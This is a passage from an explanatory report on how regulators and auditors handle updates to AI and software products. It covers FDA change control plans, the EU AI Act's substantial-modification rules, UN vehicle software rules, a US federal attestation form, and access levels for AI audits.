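Some summaries are more useful. The one for Clarius OB AI, which measures a fetus on ultrasound images, lists four planned changes with the reason, tests and expected effects of each, according to *Predetermined Change Control Plans*.

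Researchers disagree on which devices have plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 15 radiology devices with plans in 2024. The review of 34 radiology plans places 22 of them in 2025, which leaves at most 12 for all other years, including 2024. Its researchers had to settle nine of the 34 cases by hand because the FDA's database and the device summaries did not match.

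### What a plan leaves out

A developer can plan only for changes it foresees. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* argues that this is a serious limit for innovative products, whose developers often don't know when they apply what they will want to change. This may be one reason so few developers have used plans, although Dabek and colleagues say the barriers haven't been identified.

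Training also has a random element, so the same method and data can produce one model that passes and another that fails. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) points out that neither US nor EU rules explicitly require developers to report how often a training method misses its targets. The hospital would want to know this, because a model that passed only after nineteen failed training runs may have passed by luck.

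A plan is also no stronger than the evidence for the original device. Most AI medical devices reach the US market through the FDA's 510(k) route, in which the developer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* notes that this route does not require prospective testing on patients, and that many devices therefore enter the market with little or no clinical evaluation. An update can pass a comparison with such a device even though nobody knows whether either version helps patients.

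One useful safeguard in this route is that a competitor comparing its product with a device that has a plan must use the version the FDA authorised, before any changes made under the plan. Otherwise, the new product could pass the comparison by matching a device that another company's updates had made worse.

Monitoring after release could make up for some of these weaknesses. However, *AEGIS* argues that the FDA's main source of reports, its database of adverse events, cannot capture gradual decline, because a slow loss of accuracy is not a reportable event. If the alarm model's sensitivity fell from 80% to 74% over a year, there might be no single incident to report.

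### When another company supplies the model

The developer of the language model that reads the nurses' notes rents it to many customers and may replace it at a time that is inconvenient for all of them. If the note software were a medical device, the company selling it could promise to test every update, but it could keep that promise only if the old model stayed available until the tests were complete. Google redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to its successor on the day it announced the change, so customers had no time to test the new model before the switch.

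In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency asked how device makers should detect and evaluate changes to another company's model. The agency is considering controls ranging from a note in the device maker's own quality records to FDA authorisation before the change. The discussion paper (FDA, 2026) is an early request for views, open for comment until 19 October, and does not change any policy.

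According to Covington (2026), the device maker would have to evaluate the finished device and could not rely on an evaluation of the underlying model. This is sensible because the same language model may summarise notes well under one set of instructions and badly under another.

The FDA suggested a voluntary "master file" to let developers share confidential information with it. The model's developer would send the information to the FDA, and device makers could refer to the file in their applications. The FDA could then examine details that the developer would not show to the device maker or the hospital. The file would help with an update only if the developer kept it current.

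The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. That trade could be reasonable for software whose uses nobody can list in advance. But it moves some of the risk to the first patients, and there is little sign in the published radiology plans that developers are ready to describe that monitoring.

Device makers may also use a second language model to judge the first one's answers. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on plans sets no standard for how accurate such a judge must be. The paper proposes that developers document an independent clinical evaluation of any update a model helped select. The proposal is untested, and 19 of the paper's 66 references are preprints. But it addresses a real danger, since a judge that shares the tested model's weaknesses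 could approve a worse version.

### Substantial modification in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act uses a similar idea for "high-risk" systems. Before selling one, the provider (the Act's word for the developer) must complete a conformity assessment to establish that it meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. A change counts as substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The Act is law, but its requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

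A provider can therefore avoid repeated assessments by describing future changes in its original technical documentation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed this description must be. One provider might try to meet the rule by writing "We will retrain the model every year", and another by submitting a full protocol with pass marks. The FDA's guidance is more specific, so a developer that sells in both markets may well use its US plan as a starting point for its EU documentation.

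For many high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, the provider does the assessment itself. Self-assessment is cheap and quick, and the provider knows the system best. But it also leaves the provider to decide whether a change is substantial and so requires a new assessment, which the provider would have to pay for.

Medical devices also come under a separate EU law, under which outside organisations called notified bodies oversee many changes. The two laws define a significant change differently, so a developer may have to check whether an update is significant under each law and could get different answers. A proposed reform would add change control plans to the device law. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost and paperwork of reassessment now often lead manufacturers to sell models that never change. These models are easier to test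 but remain exposed to drift.

Under Article 25, a deployer or other organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must inform it of known limitations and failures where relevant. This could matter to hospitals that retrain a supplier's model on their own patients' data, as many do with Epic's second sepsis model in the United States. The hospital would probably not become the provider if the supplier had foreseen local retraining and described it in the first assessment. Otherwise, a hospital that retrained the model to make it more accurate could become responsible for the entire assessment.

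Other deployers have lighter duties. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and report serious incidents. The Act does not require a hospital to repeat an accuracy test on its own patients after each update.

### Updates to approved vehicles

United Nations Regulation No. 156 sets rules for carmakers specifically on software updates. It applies in the European Union, Japan and other places that have adopted it. An authority there approves each type of vehicle before sale, so regulators needed a way to handle software that changes after approval.

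The authority first examines the carmaker's system for managing updates and certifies it for up to three years. The carmaker then assesses whether each update affects a function the authority approved, such as braking or steering. If it does, the carmaker may need an extension of the approval or a new one. An identification number in the vehicle shows which approved software it runs.

The regulation also requires carmakers to protect updates against tampering and to tell owners about them. If an installation fails, the vehicle must return to the previous software version or go into a safe state. A similar fallback requirement would have helped CrowdStrike's customers.

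The carmaker still does most of the work, including deciding whether an update affects an approved function. If it wrongly decides that the update doesn't, the authority might never see the update. For example, an engineer might change how an automated car predicts other road users' movements, as Waymo did in August 2025. The engineer may consider this a small improvement and not expect it to affect how the car behaves near a stopped school bus.

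In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles. The regulator does not approve vehicles before sale, but it can investigate them and order recalls afterwards. Because they don't need prior approval, carmakers can correct faults quickly, but the first outside check on an update may come only after an incident on the road.

### A form for federal suppliers

The US government has also tried to get better attestations as a buyer of software. In September 2022 the White House budget office told federal agencies to use software only from producers that attested to secure development practices. The government's cybersecurity agency published a common form for these attestations in March 2024. A company's chief executive or a representative had to sign it, and a false statement could lead to prosecution.

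The signatory confirmed, for example, that the producer protected the computers used to build its software, kept track of outside code and checked for known weaknesses. A producer could have an approved outside assessor examine its practices instead. The rule covered software developed after the policy began, older software that received a major new version, and services that the producer changed continuously.

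The form could apply to frequent updates because it described how a company works, and a good process can stay in place across versions. For the same reason, it provided little evidence of how well a particular model performed.

In January 2026 the budget office withdrew the requirement. Agencies can still ask for the form, but each now decides what assurance it needs from a supplier. This avoids paperwork for harmless software, but it weakens one advantage of a common rule, because a developer is more likely to answer the whole federal government than one small agency. Buying power had helped the veterans' hospitals in 1998, when their suppliers answered far more often than the companies the FDA wrote to.

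### What an auditor needs to see

None of these arrangements gives an outsider regular access to a model's internals. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need it. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read the answers. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's weights and calculations, and train it further to see what it can do. The paper adds a third kind, "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

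White-box access makes it easier to search for failures. With black-box access, an auditor of the alarm model would have to try many combinations of pulse, blood pressure and laboratory values. An auditor with the weights can calculate which small changes to a patient's values would lower the risk score most, and test those first. This uses the available time better, though the auditor may still miss some dangerous combinations.

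After an update, outside-the-box access may be the most valuable kind. The training records could show whether the developer had trained the new version on the test patients, and the development log could show how many attempts it needed to pass. Both would be hard to establish from the model's answers.

Auditing every version in depth would be too slow and expensive to be practical for most products. If an audit takes six weeks and the developer releases a version every two weeks, three new versions will have appeared by the time the auditor finishes. Auditors could instead examine the developer's testing process once a year and inspect a few versions chosen at random, much as the FDA's contractors visited a sample of device makers in 1999. The developer would not know which versions they would choose, so it would have a reason to test all of them properly.

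Developers also worry about secrecy, because anyone who steals the weights can copy the product, and medical training data may contain private information. Casper and colleagues suggest technical, physical and legal safeguards. For example, an auditor could work on the developer's premises, or run approved tests on its servers without taking a copy. Cryptographic proofs and secure processors can protect some of the same material, but they suit tests specified in advance, and an auditor also needs the freedom to investigate anything odd.

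An auditor is less likely to be independent if the developer chooses and pays it, because it then has a reason to avoid findings that could lose it the next contract. A regulator or a group of hospitals could choose the auditor instead, with the developer paying a fixed fee. The auditor would also need the right to publish its main findings, since a developer that can suppress bad reports will publish only good ones.

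An auditor who works inside the company all year could more easily keep up with updates and see problems that never reach a formal report. But the auditor would also work alongside the people being audited, and might come to accept their deadlines as a good reason to require less evidence. Rotating auditors regularly and having a separate organization employ them would reduce this risk, though each new auditor would need time to learn how the system works.

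*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposed that audit reports state one of four assurance levels. The lowest comes from a time-limited audit, and the highest from continuous checks that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Such labels would help a hospital distinguish a two-week review from a year of close inspection. Without them, a developer might advertise both in the same words.

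Even an auditor with full access to the developer would not see what happens on a hospital ward, where a laboratory result may arrive late or a nurse may ignore an alarm. Most of the checks that the four regimes below require also take place away from the deployer.

| Regime | Who makes the claim | Who checks it | Setting of the check | What requires a new check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | Developer | FDA reviews the plan; developer tests each update | Mainly records from other hospitals | A planned change needs the agreed tests; a significant change outside the plan needs a new application |
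| EU AI Act, once its high-risk rules apply | Provider | Provider or an outside body, depending on the product | Mainly technical documents and the provider's tests | A substantial modification that the first assessment did not foresee |
| UN vehicle update rule | Carmaker | Approval authority, after the carmaker has assessed the update | Carmaker's update process and the vehicle type | A change that affects an approved function |
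| US federal software form, optional since January 2026 | Software producer | Usually nobody outside the company; sometimes an assessor | Producer's development process | Under the former rule, a major new version of older software brought it within the requirement |
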